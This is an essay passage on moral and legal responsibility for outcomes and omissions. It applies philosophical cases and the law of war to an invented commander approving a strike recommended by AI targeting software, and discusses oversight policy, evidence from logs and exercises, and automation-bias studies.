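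Swenson replies that actions have no such condition. Suppose the device in Fischer's voting example would take over only once Jones intended to vote for Carter, and he votes for Reagan without its help. Frankfurt's followers will say he is responsible for his vote. On Clarke's condition, he is not responsible for refraining from voting for Carter, although he refrained simply by voting for Reagan. Clarke thinks we should expect such differences, because an omission may be just the absence of an action and not a special kind of action. But this doesn't explain why an absence should require an alternative when an action does not.

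### Blaming John after all

In *Semicompatibilism and Moral Responsibility for Actions and Omissions*, Cyr agrees with Swenson that the cases do not differ in any relevant way, but reasons in the opposite direction. Cyr argues that because John is responsible in Hero, he is also responsible in Sloth, Penned-in Sharks and Sharks. On this view, responsibility does not require alternatives, whether for acts or for omissions.

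Cyr explains why we are inclined to excuse John in Sharks by imagining him in a bank during a robbery. He is near an alarm button, but the robbers are pointing guns at him. The guns make it impossible for him to stop the robbery and are also why he doesn't try. Most real cases of "I couldn't help it" are like this, so we tend to excuse John in Sharks as well. But the sharks had nothing to do with his staying on the beach, and it would be disgraceful to offer them as an excuse to the child's parents. Cyr also cites Florian Cova's finding that people's intuitions about Sharks are mixed.

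Cyr also argues against requiring alternatives only for omissions. On that view, if determinism were true, so that earlier causes determined everything that happens, and this meant nobody could do otherwise, we would be responsible for what we do but never for what we fail to do. Fischer suggested in 2017 that only complex omissions require alternatives. But letting a child starve is a complex omission, and Cyr thinks a parent's responsibility for it should not depend on whether determinism is true.

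The table shows whether John is responsible for failing to save the child, or for saving the child in Hero.

| Case | Fischer and Ravizza | Clarke | Swenson's argument | Cyr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharks | No | No | No | Yes |
| Penned-in Sharks | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Sloth | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hero | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Swenson anticipated Cyr's reversal and resists it because he is more confident that the sharks excuse John than that Jones is responsible. Sharks is the more realistic case, and Widerker's question about what Jones should have done instead makes Jones's responsibility less certain. According to Cyr, who disagrees, Swenson has since suggested that John is just as blameworthy with the sharks there as without them, but for fewer things. This suggestion is useful for a judge because John showed the same indifference as a man who lets a child drown in safe water,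 and we can blame him as much for it without also blaming him for not carrying out an impossible rescue.

### Not striking D

John saw the child and decided not to help, but Adler had never heard of D. To make their cases alike, suppose a staff officer tells her about D, a fourth target where a strike would kill nobody, and offers to put it on her screen. She wants to finish quickly, so she ignores him and approves B.

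If D was removed because no aircraft could have struck it before dawn, she is in John's position in Sharks. Fischer and Ravizza, Clarke and Swenson would say that she isn't responsible for failing to strike D, though she may be to blame for ignoring the offer. Cyr would hold her responsible for the failure, since the lack of time had nothing to do with why she ignored the officer.

If D was merely hidden, and the officer could have shown it to her in time, she is more like the John whom the biologist would have protected. She would have been able to strike D if she had intended to, so Clarke's condition doesn't excuse her. Neither Swenson's argument nor Cyr's helps her, because she could have overcome any obstacle by accepting the officer's offer. Fischer and Ravizza's test may clear her if we hold fixed the fact that the officer did not put D on her screen. A judge should reject that result,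 because the officer left D off her screen only because she ignored him.

In the original case, nobody mentions D to Adler and she has no way to open the full list. Clarke adds that lacking the power even to intend something seems to undermine a person's responsibility for not doing it. Adler couldn't intend to strike a target she had never heard of, so on this view she isn't responsible for failing to strike D, whether it was hidden or removed.

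Cyr's approach also clears her in version 2, where she would have chosen D. Like the guns in the bank, the display cut-off both prevented her from striking D and explains why she didn't. Version 1 is harder, because she would have rejected D anyway. But one account that Cyr sketches makes people responsible for omissions they intended, and Adler had no intention about D at all. (The law of war may also require a commander to choose the less harmful of two similar targets, which raises a separate question about targets she couldn't see.)

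### What someone else would have done

In version 4, Adler can say that the civilians at B would have died anyway, because a second officer would have approved the strike. Elizabeth could say something similar in Missile, a case of Fischer and Ravizza's that Whittle (2017) retells in *Responsibility in Context*. She launches a missile that devastates a city, but if she had not, Carla would have launched it with exactly the same consequences. Elizabeth still seems responsible for the devastation.

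To judge what Elizabeth is responsible for, it helps to distinguish a particular event from the general fact that some such event occurs, as Fischer and Ravizza (1992) do in *The Inevitable*. How a particular event came about is part of what makes it that event, so if Carla had launched the missile, the devastation would have been a different event. The general fact that someone devastated the city would have been the same. Elizabeth could therefore have prevented the particular event but not the general fact.

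Peter van Inwagen, who defends the view that responsibility requires alternatives, thinks people are responsible only for outcomes they could have prevented. Michon's *La responsabilité pour ce qui est inévitable* (2017) discusses his example of a rider on a runaway horse. The rider can steer the horse but can't stop it, and he takes the road to Rome because he wants it to do damage there. He doesn't know that the other road also leads to Rome. Van Inwagen says the rider isn't responsible for the general fact that the horse does damage in Rome, and would say the same of an assassin whose victim a second gunman would otherwise have shot. On his view, they are responsible at most for the particular damage and the particular death.

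Fischer and Ravizza agree that people sometimes aren't responsible for a general fact. In an example from their 1992 paper, someone has already launched a missile at Washington, and Joan can only deflect it to a less populated part of the city. She may be responsible for which part of the city it hits, but not for the fact that it hits Washington. But they deny that the waiting gunman excuses the assassin. They distinguish the two cases with the same sensitivity test they use for omissions, which works as follows in version 4.

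1. Adler pressed the approve button after ordinary deliberation, which could have led her to decline for a good enough reason.
2. Imagine that she had pressed the decline button instead.
3. Leave out any triggering event that did not actually occur. The second officer never approved the strike, so imagine that he still doesn't.
4. Ask whether civilians at B would still have died in the strike. They would not have.

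The deaths were therefore sensitive to how Adler moved her hands, so she can be responsible for the general fact that civilians died at B, even though she couldn't have prevented it. Joan fails the test because the missile is already in the air and will hit Washington however she moves.

However, the objection about the loose sharks applies here too. The second officer would have approved B only because Adler had declined. If an event that her own act would have led to can't count as a triggering event, we can't leave out his approval, and the test excuses her. It would also excuse Elizabeth, which is the opposite of what Fischer and Ravizza want. Byrd's proposal would avoid this by leaving out the officer's choice, but it would excuse Adler if a timer, rather than an officer, would have approved B a minute later.

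On Whittle's simpler condition, a person is responsible for an outcome only if something she is responsible for caused it. Elizabeth's missile, not Carla's, devastated the city. Similarly, Adler's approval caused the strike while the second officer only waited, and replacing that officer with a timer would make no difference. John's inaction on the beach, by contrast, did not affect whether the child drowned.

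Michon doubts that this causal difference matters morally. Suppose you throw a railway switch and send a train along a track where a dog is tied up. In one version, the other track would have led back to the dog. In the second, somebody else would have thrown the switch if you hadn't. Frankfurt's followers hold you responsible for the dog's death only in the second version. Michon accepts that the two versions have different causal structures, but argues that you are responsible for an outcome only if acting otherwise would have prevented it.

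An example from Fischer and Ravizza gives a strong reason to reject Michon's condition. Charlie and Betty shoot the president at the same moment, neither knowing about the other, and either bullet alone would have been fatal. If Betty's shot excuses Charlie, Charlie's shot excuses Betty, and nobody is even partly responsible for the fact that the president is dead. Similarly, if the second officer's readiness excuses Adler, neither of them is responsible for the fact that civilians died at B, because the second officer did nothing. An army could give every commander this excuse by assigning each one a deputy with standing orders to approve.

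### When every target means civilian deaths

A strike on any of the three targets on Adler's screen is expected to kill civilians. If she approves one when she could have declined and nobody else would have approved a strike, she is responsible both for the fact that civilians died and for which civilians died. That doesn't by itself make her blameworthy, because destroying the ammunition may have justified the deaths.

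Suppose that when the officer gets the list, another officer has already fired a missile at A, and she can only redirect it to B or C. She is then in Joan's position. If she redirects it to B, she is responsible for the fact that it hit B rather than A, and she deserves credit for cutting the expected deaths from six to three, but she isn't responsible for the fact that civilians died. If the missile had been heading for B and she had redirected it to A, she could be to blame for the three extra deaths, but still not for the fact that civilians died.

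A case is harder to judge when nobody has fired but the software will automatically strike A unless Adler chooses a target within four minutes. She picks B to save three people. The automatic strike is a triggering event that never occurred, so Fischer and Ravizza's test leaves it out, and by that test the deaths depended on her. But Fischer and Ravizza also hold that a person isn't responsible for an outcome if she brought it about solely because she believed she couldn't prevent it. This condition seems to clear Adler if she chose B only because civilians would die whatever she did, but it would not clear her if she wanted to strike B anyway.

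The same condition seems to excuse too much in version 4. Suppose Adler knows about the second officer and approves B only because she thinks she can't stop the strike. Under it, she isn't responsible for the deaths, although approving saved nobody. A judge can still blame her for approving, since she could have refused to take part.

Anyone who blames her for an outcome should also say which fact they mean. If the enemy would have used the ammunition to shell a town that morning, declining the strike might have prevented civilian deaths at B without preventing civilian deaths altogether.

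### Failing together

Sartorio (2004), in *How to Be Responsible for Something Without Causing It*, argues that people can be responsible for outcomes they did not cause. In the paper's example, dangerous chemicals are leaking at a plant and will explode unless two workers press their buttons at the same moment. The workers are in separate rooms and can't contact each other. Both know what they are supposed to do, but both keep reading their magazines, and the plant explodes.

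Each worker could say that pressing one button would not have prevented the explosion. If that excused them, nobody would be responsible for an explosion that happened because both behaved badly. Sartorio concludes that each is responsible. Now suppose a machine was meant to press the second button, but the button jammed. The remaining worker is to blame for not trying, but by luck, she does not seem to be responsible for the explosion itself.

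Sartorio thinks the worker's failure didn't cause the explosion in either case. If it were a cause when the other button is jammed, then John would also have caused the child's death, even though the sharks would have stopped him. It also can't be a cause when the other worker fails, because what her failure caused doesn't depend on whether a person or a machine failed in the other room. So when both workers fail, the worker is responsible for an explosion that her own failure did not cause. Their joint failure to press both buttons caused it, and each worker is responsible for that joint failure. On this view, a person is responsible for an outcome only if she is responsible for something that caused it, but that cause need not be her own act or omission.

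Whittle agrees about who is responsible, but thinks each worker's failure did cause the explosion. Whittle argues that whether something counts as a cause depends partly on which possibilities we should take seriously. We expect workers to press their buttons, whereas a jammed button will probably stay jammed. Whittle also doubts that the difference between people and machines is what matters. If the only shark near the child were old, lazy and well fed, John would probably have survived, and its presence would not excuse him.

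Sartorio's argument would matter for a system that launched a strike automatically unless two officers objected. If Adler and a colleague each ignored the warning, neither could escape responsibility by pointing out that one objection would not have been enough. If her colleague's console had frozen, she would be responsible for failing to object but, on Sartorio's view, not for the deaths. In version 4 a judge doesn't need this argument, because Adler's approval caused the strike.

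### Three accusations in four versions

The table assumes that declining was right, that Adler could see this when she had the estimates, and that she approved B for reasons of her own. It also assumes that D was hidden, that she had no way to find it, and that she was not responsible for the short list.

| Accusation | Version 1: she would have rejected D | Version 2: she would have chosen D | Version 3: no civilian estimates | Version 4: a second officer was waiting |
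|---|---|---|---|---|
| She struck B | To blame | To blame, because she could have declined | To blame for approving it without knowing how many civilians it might kill | To blame for approving it |
| She didn't strike D | Not to blame, because she never decided against it | Not to blame, because the cut-off kept it from her | Not to blame | Not to blame |
| Civilians died at B | To blame, because declining would have prevented it | To blame, for the same reason | To blame for risking it; for disregarding the three expected deaths only if she could have got the estimate | To blame on Whittle's condition, because her approval caused it; not on Michon's, because it would have happened anyway |

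## How the law of war treats a limited choice

A court's verdict on Adler could differ from the moral verdicts. The law of war sometimes makes responsibility depend on what a person could have done instead, much as PAP does, but courts also consider what the person knew, why they acted and what a lenient verdict would encourage other soldiers to do. Courts may therefore convict someone who deserves little blame or acquit someone who deserves a lot.

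### Orders and moral choice

Most of the defendants at Nuremberg had acted under Hitler's orders, and their lawyers argued that this excused them. Principle IV of the *Formulation of the Nurnberg Principles*, adopted by the UN's International Law Commission in 1950, restates the tribunal's answer that a superior's order does not relieve a person of responsibility "provided a moral choice was in fact possible to him". The tribunal's charter had stated only that orders don't excuse a defendant, though they may reduce the punishment. The judges added the idea of moral choice and called it the "true test".

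Principle IV resembles PAP but covers only the excuse of acting under orders. A soldier who had a moral choice can't use that excuse. It doesn't strictly follow that a soldier without a moral choice goes free, although the words "true test" suggest that he should. A moral choice also seems to require more than a bare alternative. A soldier whose officer orders him at gunpoint to shoot a prisoner can still refuse and die, so he has no excuse on a literal reading of PAP, though a court might well find that he had no moral choice.

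Adler had a moral choice if she could decline without serious danger to herself. The three-row screen and the general's impatience did not remove that choice.

The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, treats orders differently. Under Article 33, an order excuses a soldier only if he had a legal duty to obey it, he didn't know it was unlawful, and it wasn't manifestly unlawful. Apart from the duty to obey, the excuse depends on what he knew or should have seen, not on whether he could have refused.

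### Killing under threat of death

Dražen Erdemović was a soldier in the Bosnian Serb army who helped shoot Muslim men after the fall of Srebrenica in July 1995. He said that he refused at first, and that the others told him to line up with the victims if he felt sorry for them. He pleaded guilty, and the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) sentenced him to ten years in prison. On appeal, the judges had to decide whether duress, meaning a threat to life or limb, could have cleared him altogether.

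The ICTY Appeals Chamber ruled by three to two that duress is no complete defence for a soldier who kills innocent people (*The Appeals Chamber rules that Drazen Erdemovic should enter a new plea*, 1997). Judges McDonald and Vohrah, in the majority, accepted that a person under duress is less blameworthy. But they wanted to deter soldiers from killing civilians, and they feared that commanders could otherwise secure impunity for their men by threatening them. They also expected soldiers to resist threats better than civilians do. In their view, a court could do justice to a coerced soldier through the sentence, and in some cases impose no punishment at all. Erdemović later received five years. Under this rule, a court can convict a soldier even if it hardly blames him morally.

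Judge Cassese, the tribunal's president, disagreed. His dissent, which the ICTY also published, allows a defence of duress if four conditions are met.

1. The person acted under an immediate threat of severe and irreparable harm to life or limb.
2. He had no adequate way to avert it.
3. The crime was not disproportionate to the threat.
4. He had not brought the situation on himself.

The third condition is hardest to meet when the crime is killing, because a judge cannot easily say that one person's life is worth more than another's. Cassese thought it could be met if the victims would almost certainly have died anyway. If a member of a firing squad refuses and is shot, he dies along with the victims and saves nobody. Judge Stephen agreed. The old English rule that a man should die rather than kill an innocent person rests on the assumption that his death would save that person, and on Erdemović's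 account, his own death would not have saved the victims.

Cassese found support in trials after the Second World War. Courts tended to reject a duress defense when a defendant had chosen his own life over his victim's, but allowed it in principle when a group execution would have gone ahead without him. In 1954 a German court acquitted all but one of 19 policemen who had shot 110 Jews from the Warsaw ghetto. Cassese had serious doubts about the facts that German courts had accepted in most of these cases. Acquittals like this one make the majority's fears easier to understand.

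Adler can't use Cassese's argument in version 4 because nobody has threatened her, even though the second officer may make the deaths at B inevitable. For Cassese, the fact that the victims would have died anyway helps to show that giving in to a threat was proportionate, but it is not a defence by itself.

Article 31 of the Rome Statute is closer to Cassese's view than to the majority's, because it allows a defence of duress without excluding killing. The defence requires that a threat of imminent death, or of continuing or imminent serious bodily harm, caused the person's conduct. He must also have acted "necessarily and reasonably" to avoid the threat, without intending to cause a greater harm than the one he sought to avoid.

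This last requirement matters for the dispute over PAP. Suppose a soldier's commander threatens to shoot him unless he kills a prisoner, but the soldier hates the prisoner and kills him for that reason alone. If the threat left him no real alternative, he has an excuse under PAP but not under Article 31, because the threat didn't cause him to kill. Frankfurt would agree that he has no excuse. Alternatives still matter under Article 31, since a soldier who could easily have escaped did not need to kill. To use the defence, a soldier has to show both that he had no reasonable way out and that this was why he acted.

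### Precautions before an attack

Adler faces no threat, so the rules that matter most to her are the precautions in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The article imposes five duties relevant to her strike.

1. Do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one.
2. Take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and tactics, so as to avoid or at least minimize harm to civilians.
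3. Do not launch an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage anticipated.
4. Cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the harm would be excessive.
5. When a choice is possible between military targets that offer a similar advantage, select the one expected to endanger civilians least.

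States generally take "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including military circumstances.

The fifth duty makes the lawfulness of a strike depend on the alternatives to it. Even if six deaths at A would not have been excessive, Adler would have broken this rule by approving A, because B offered the same advantage with three. In PAP the lack of an alternative excuses a person, whereas here the presence of one can make an otherwise lawful strike unlawful. (The United States has not ratified the protocol and has denied that this duty binds it as customary law. The International Committee of the Red Cross thinks that it binds every state.)

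The fourth duty requires Adler to cancel a strike only on certain grounds, and the arrival of a better target is not one of them. If the estimate for B rose to 30 deaths after she approved the strike, and that was excessive, she would have to cancel it. If D appeared on her screen instead, the fourth duty would not require her to cancel, but the fifth might still require her to switch to D, as long as she could recall the attack on B.

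### When a choice is "possible"

Whether the fifth duty required D depends first on the delay. If the ammunition might have left during those 15 minutes, D didn't offer a similar advantage, and Adler could lawfully prefer B, as she would have done in version 1. If the delay would have lost nothing of military value, the answer depends on what makes a choice "possible".

If "possible" means possible in fact, the rule required Adler to choose D whenever an aircraft could have struck it before dawn, even though she had never heard of it. This reading protects the people at B best, but it demands something she had no way of doing. If "possible" means that the screen showed both targets, she complied by choosing B. But then an army could make almost any strike comply by shortening the list. If the screen showed only A, striking A would be lawful, even though it would cause twice as many deaths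 as striking B.

A middle option is to ask what the commander knew. This fits better with how the law usually judges commanders, but applied strictly it rewards officers who avoid finding out. An officer who could open the full list by pressing a button could keep her choice "impossible" by never pressing it.

Courts have faced a similar problem with commanders who were wrong about the facts. In 1944 General Lothar Rendulic was retreating through northern Norway and believed that a large Soviet force was close behind him. He ordered his troops to remove the people of Finnmark and destroy whatever might shelter or supply the enemy. The Soviets did not pursue him as he had feared, and the US military tribunal that tried him at Nuremberg accepted that, in retrospect, the destruction may have been unnecessary. It acquitted him on this charge in 1948 because the conditions, as they appeared to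 him, could honestly have led him to think it urgently necessary. (It convicted him of other crimes.)

A commander's honesty alone is no longer a sufficient defence. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) describes the reasonable-commander standard, which asks what a trained and competent commander would have decided in similar conditions. The decision must be a good-faith assessment of the information known at the time. In the 2003 Galić case, the Yugoslavia tribunal also expected an attacker to make reasonable use of the information available. A commander who bypasses a warning that her intelligence is out of date, as senior officers reportedly did before the strike at Minab, would therefore have a weaker defence than Rendulic had.

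"Possible" is best read by this standard too. A choice was possible for Adler if forces could have struck D in time and a reasonable officer in her position would have found out about it. In the table, it is assumed that a 15-minute delay would have lost nothing of military value, except in the last column, where dawn would have come first.

| What "possible" means | D was hidden and she couldn't open the list | She knew of a button that opened the list, and had time | D could not be struck before dawn |
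|---|---|---|---|
| Possible in fact | She had to choose D over B | She had to choose D over B | B was lawful under this rule |
| Known to her | B was lawful under this rule | B was lawful unless she pressed the button | B was lawful under this rule |
| Shown on her screen | B was lawful under this rule | B was lawful unless she pressed the button | B was lawful under this rule |
| Within reach of a reasonable commander | B was lawful for her, but whoever cut the list may have broken the rule | She had to open the list and choose D | B was lawful under this rule |

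In the first column, the duty may still have bound someone else. The duties to verify targets, take precautions and refrain from excessive attacks fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025) treats this phrase as one of the few clear references in the law to a human decision-maker. A staff officer who sets the display to three rows, knowing that less harmful targets often rank fourth, seems to be one of those who plan the attack.

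In version 3, nobody can judge whether the deaths at B would be excessive without some idea of how many to expect. If Adler's staff could have given her the figure in time, asking for it was feasible, and a reasonable officer would have asked.

Even a clear breach of the fifth duty is not necessarily a crime. Her country may be responsible for the breach, but under the Rome Statute a disproportionate attack is a war crime only if the person who launched it knew the harm to civilians would be clearly excessive compared with the military advantage. Three civilian deaths in a strike on an important ammunition supply might not meet that test. An officer who saw D and struck B to save herself 15 minutes could therefore escape conviction, even though most people would think she deserved some blame.

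### Other people's crimes

A commander can also be guilty of a crime that someone else committed. Under Articles 86 and 87 of the protocol, she must try to prevent and punish breaches by her subordinates. She is responsible if she knew, or had information from which she should have concluded, that a subordinate was committing or about to commit a breach, and she failed to take all feasible measures within her power. This doctrine of command responsibility does require an alternative, since a commander is not guilty under it of failing to do something beyond her power. Clarke's account of omissions has a similar condition.

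Command responsibility doesn't make Adler guilty of what her software does, because software can't commit a crime and is not a subordinate. She could be liable if she knew that an analyst was deliberately listing homes as ammunition stores and did nothing. Her general could be liable in the same way if he knew that she was approving unlawful strikes.

### Lawyers on decision support

Nobody had yet been prosecuted for a war crime committed with AI-enabled targeting when Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, considered how courts would apply these rules to it. Lawyers are therefore predicting what courts will do, and they disagree about how much a human's approval matters.

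Dorsey and Bo (2025) warn in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that these systems may constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. In a solo paper, Dorsey explains how this could happen to a commander who still makes the final choice. The commander may anchor on the software's first estimate and adjust too little when new information arrives, or lose the skill of judging for herself because she rarely practises it. Dorsey also criticizes the "non-combatant casualty cut-off value", a number of expected civilian deaths below which a strike might not need higher-level approval. With a cut-off of five, B would pass and A would go to a superior. But the cut-off compares B only with a number, so it doesn't show that D would have killed nobody.

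Villar, in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, goes further. Article 57 requires people to assess each target in its context. Villar argues that software strips out that context when it turns raw data into a target ready for attack, so the officer who approves the target isn't exercising the judgment the law requires. Villar doesn't object to software that only presents information and leaves people to identify lawful targets. The argument is persuasive for an officer who spends 20 seconds on a name, but less so for Adler if she has live video of B and four minutes to watch it. The same argument would also count against relying on a staff officer's briefing.

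In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler argues that the commander remains responsible whatever the software does. Filler considers trusting an algorithm without questioning it ethically the same as ordering fire on an unverified report. He compares the commander to a ship's captain who was asleep during a negligent collision but still loses her post, because she was responsible for building a crew that could act safely without her. If there is a gap in accountability, he thinks institutions created it by choice or negligence. He adds that refusing to use AI can also be wrong if using it would have spared civilians.

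Bo is more worried about blaming the wrong person. People kept blaming pilots for accidents as automation took over more of the flying, and a court might treat the user of a targeting system the same way. Bo expects prosecutions to focus less on intent and launching attacks, and more on foreseeable risks and failures of supervision. Bo also rejects Kevin Jon Heller's argument that AI creates no special problem unless more mistakes go unpunished with AI than with human soldiers, because Bo thinks the existing gap in accountability doesn't justify accepting another.

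Filler and Bo disagree less than they seem to, because they have different penalties in mind. A navy may remove a captain from her post to make its other captains more careful, even if she did little wrong. Sending her to prison would require much better evidence of what she knew and could have done. Likewise, an army could relieve Adler of command for relying on a list she never questioned, even if no one had shown that she committed a crime.

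More immediately, officers may not know which standard applies. In 2026, The Cove, the Australian Army's forum for professional discussion, published an article about an officer who has 90 seconds to decide on a target that an ally's software has recommended. The officer's lawyer has 30 seconds to give advice, and the officer has to ask him whether the ally's standard applies or Australia's. According to the article, published Australian doctrine has no settled answer. The article's proposed procedures include five questions for the lawyer to ask, about matters such as proportionality, the source of the data and the rules of engagement. The five do not include whether a less harmful target would achieve the same result. The last question is what the commander would ask with ten more seconds, and Adler could use it to ask what the screen had left out.

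### Treaty talks and military policy

The main allied policies describe the human's role in general terms. According to The Cove's article, the US directive on autonomy in weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", British policy for "appropriate human oversight", and NATO's principles for judgment, care and clear human responsibility. None of these requires software to show a commander the targets it has left out. In September 2025, 42 states called for "meaningful human control" of autonomous weapons, which could support such a requirement but doesn't explicitly include it.

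UN talks have not produced one either. On 4 September 2026, after three years of work, a group of government experts agreed on elements for a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons. The group chair's summary, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, lists human judgment and control, measures on accountability, and a requirement that people can understand a weapon's anticipated effects. It doesn't mention showing users alternative targets. Russia wanted states to decide how to exercise control, and Austria complained that a few delegations had forced important paragraphs out of the text at the last minute.

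In November the states agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports, and did not commit to binding rules. Even a binding treaty might not cover Adler's software, because the definition Villar quotes from the talks includes only systems that can engage a target without a human operator's intervention.

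## Gathering evidence from records, exercises and experiments

In an invented case we can stipulate that Adler would have chosen D, or that she would have left B alone if a school bus had stopped there. Investigators of a real strike cannot rerun the night with a different number on the screen, so they have to infer what the commander would have done from how she behaved on other occasions and from how similar people behave when someone deliberately changes the facts.

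### What a log can show

Targeting software can record every approval and rejection, how long each item was open and what the officer searched for. The approval rate is the easiest figure to calculate, but it doesn't show how well an officer identifies bad targets. Suppose two officers each review 100 targets and approve 98. The first has careful staff, so only two of her targets are bad, and she rejects both. The second has 20 bad targets on his list and rejects only two, so he approves 18 strikes that he should have stopped. To tell the officers apart, reviewers have to re-examine a sample of the approved targets, using only the information the officers had at the time.

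One rejection can be more informative than 98 approvals. If an officer's messages show that she rejected a target because a family had moved in next door, she has recognized a moral reason and acted on it at least once. If she has never rejected a target, she may never have had a good enough reason to. The investigator needs the messages as well as the log, because the log entry for a rejection would look the same if she had run out of missiles.

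Review times are hard to interpret too. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, treat the reported 20-second reviews of Lavender's targets as a sign of rubber-stamping. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, think the early reports that operators had only seconds per target were probably wrong. Even a reliable average can mislead, because 20 seconds may be enough for an officer who studied the target that morning, while a four-minute review may include an unrelated phone call.

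Comparing the same officer's reviews of different targets is more useful. If she spends 20 seconds on a tank in open desert and three minutes on a workshop beside a clinic, she is probably responding to the clinic. Logs also contain accidental experiments, such as when the software lists the same site on two nights with different estimates of civilian deaths, or when two similar targets swap places in the ranking. An investigator can then check whether her approvals followed the estimates or the ranking.

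We can rarely learn from a log why an officer failed to reject a bad target. She may have missed the reason against it, or seen the reason and given in to pressure. Amoroso and colleagues quote an anonymous source in the Israeli targeting division who said that superiors judged the division's members by how many targets they generated. Under such a rule, a run of approvals may be better evidence of pressure from superiors than of how well the officer grasps reasons.

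Interviews can help. Devitt, a researcher at the University of Queensland, proposes adding questions about responsibility to the critical decision method, in which an interviewer takes someone back through a decision she made. The best time to ask is before anyone knows how the strike turned out, because once Adler knows that investigators are looking into B, she has a motive to remember worrying about the civilians.

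### An exercise with planted reasons

An exercise lets the investigator change one fact and keep everything else the same. Suppose five officers review lists on which the software recommends one target. Sixty of the lists, 12 per officer, contain a single decisive reason not to approve it. Civilians are present in 20, the site is protected in 20, and the target has already gone in 20. After each decision, the officer writes down, without hints, what counted for and against the strike.

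Officers count as noticing a reason if they mention it, and as acting on it if they also decline the strike because of it. The results in the table are invented. Receptivity is the share of planted reasons that officers noticed, and reactivity is the share of noticed reasons that they acted on.

| Reason against approval | Lists | Noticed | Acted on | Receptivity | Reactivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
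| Civilians present | 20 | 18 | 17 | 90% | 94% |
| Protected site | 20 | 17 | 16 | 85% | 94% |
| Target already gone | 20 | 4 | 4 | 20% | 100% |
| All | 60 | 39 | 37 | 65% | 95% |

The officers catch nearly all the civilians and protected sites but hardly any of the departed targets, so their overall receptivity of 65% doesn't describe how they handle any one of these categories. The average also depends on the mix of lists. If only six of the 60 had contained departed targets, the same officers would have scored about 81%, even though they would be just as likely to miss a departed target.

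The 95% reactivity figure is even more misleading because it leaves out every reason the officers missed. They approved 23 strikes they should have declined, including 16 where the target had left. Reactivity for departed targets alone is 100%, but that figure is based on only four lists.

With only twenty lists, chance could have affected the 20% figure. The usual 95% interval runs from about 8% to 42%. Even at the top of that range, officers would notice departed targets less than half as often as they noticed civilians in the exercise, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

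That interval assumes that each list is an independent test, which may be wrong. One officer may have noticed all four of her departed targets while the other four noticed none. The pooled figure would still be a good reason to improve the screen or the training, but it would be weak evidence about any one officer. An investigator judging Adler needs her own results, which would be very uncertain with only four lists of each kind.

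Amoroso and colleagues describe a habit that explains this blind spot. People build the best story they can from the information in front of them and neglect what is missing, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called "what you see is all there is". They can see civilians in an image, but an image of a truck looks just as convincing an hour after the truck has left.

### Ordinary lists, and what the rates measure

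An officer who declined every strike and wrote "possible civilians, may be protected, may have left" each time would score 100% on all 60 lists. The exercise therefore also needs ordinary lists, on which approval is the right decision. Suppose the designers mix in 180, 36 for each officer. She would decline her 36 too, and the investigator would see that the planted reasons made no difference to her decisions.

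The best ordinary lists are copies of the planted ones with the decisive fact removed. If an officer approves a strike on a workshop when it is empty and declines when a family is inside, the family's presence probably explains the difference. Ordinary lists also keep officers from assuming that every list contains a trap, which would make them search much harder than they do at work.

The exercise can also help distinguish version 1 from version 2. If some lists include a target like D, which would spare lives but take 15 more minutes, the designers can see how often Adler chooses to wait. If she waits on nine such lists out of ten, version 2 is the better guess about the night she approved B. She would have to do the exercise before the strike, because afterwards she would know that choosing to wait helped her case.

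All these rates are only evidence about what officers can do. An officer who doesn't notice that the target has left may be able to notice, but be tired or have trouble finding the time stamp on the image. If printing the time stamp in large type raised receptivity from 20% to 85%, the officers could recognize the reason all along, but the old screen made it hard to find. Such officers may be careless or badly equipped. Officers who were told outright that the target had gone and still saw no reason to hold fire would lack the capacity itself, more like Tony, who can't see your pain as a reason.

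A high score is also limited evidence, because the officers in the exercise had no general waiting for an answer and faced no penalty for declining. An officer who acts on 95% of the reasons she notices in a classroom may give in much more often when she could lose a promotion for refusing.

### Do people defer to software?

Some real experiments already resemble this exercise. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments in which people took part in a simulated drone campaign. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial images for 650 milliseconds apiece, each with a symbol for enemies or civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer, and they didn't know that its responses were random. They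 could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire.

Although the robot had told participants that it could make mistakes, they reversed their identification in 58.3% of the cases where it disagreed in the first experiment (135 people) and 67.3% in the second (423 people). This made them much less accurate. In the first experiment, 72.1% of their initial answers were right, but only 53.8% were right after the robot disagreed.

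These results don't show that the participants were insensitive to reasons. They were unsure of their answers, with an average confidence of about 55 out of 100, and an adviser's disagreement is normally some reason to think again. They were more likely to change an answer that had been wrong, and less likely to change one that identified civilians. Holbrook and colleagues didn't test a human adviser, so the experiments don't show that people defer more to machines than to each other. The participants were not soldiers, and the task didn't resemble real target identification.

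Another earlier study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), did compare advice from an algorithm with advice from a human analyst. In it, 9,000 adults in nine countries each classified ten aircraft as friendly or hostile. After most answers, they received a recommendation from one of the two advisers, which might be wrong, and could switch. After advice from the algorithm, the estimated probability of switching was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25% for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Trust in the algorithm seems to rise with a little experience and then fall as people gain more.

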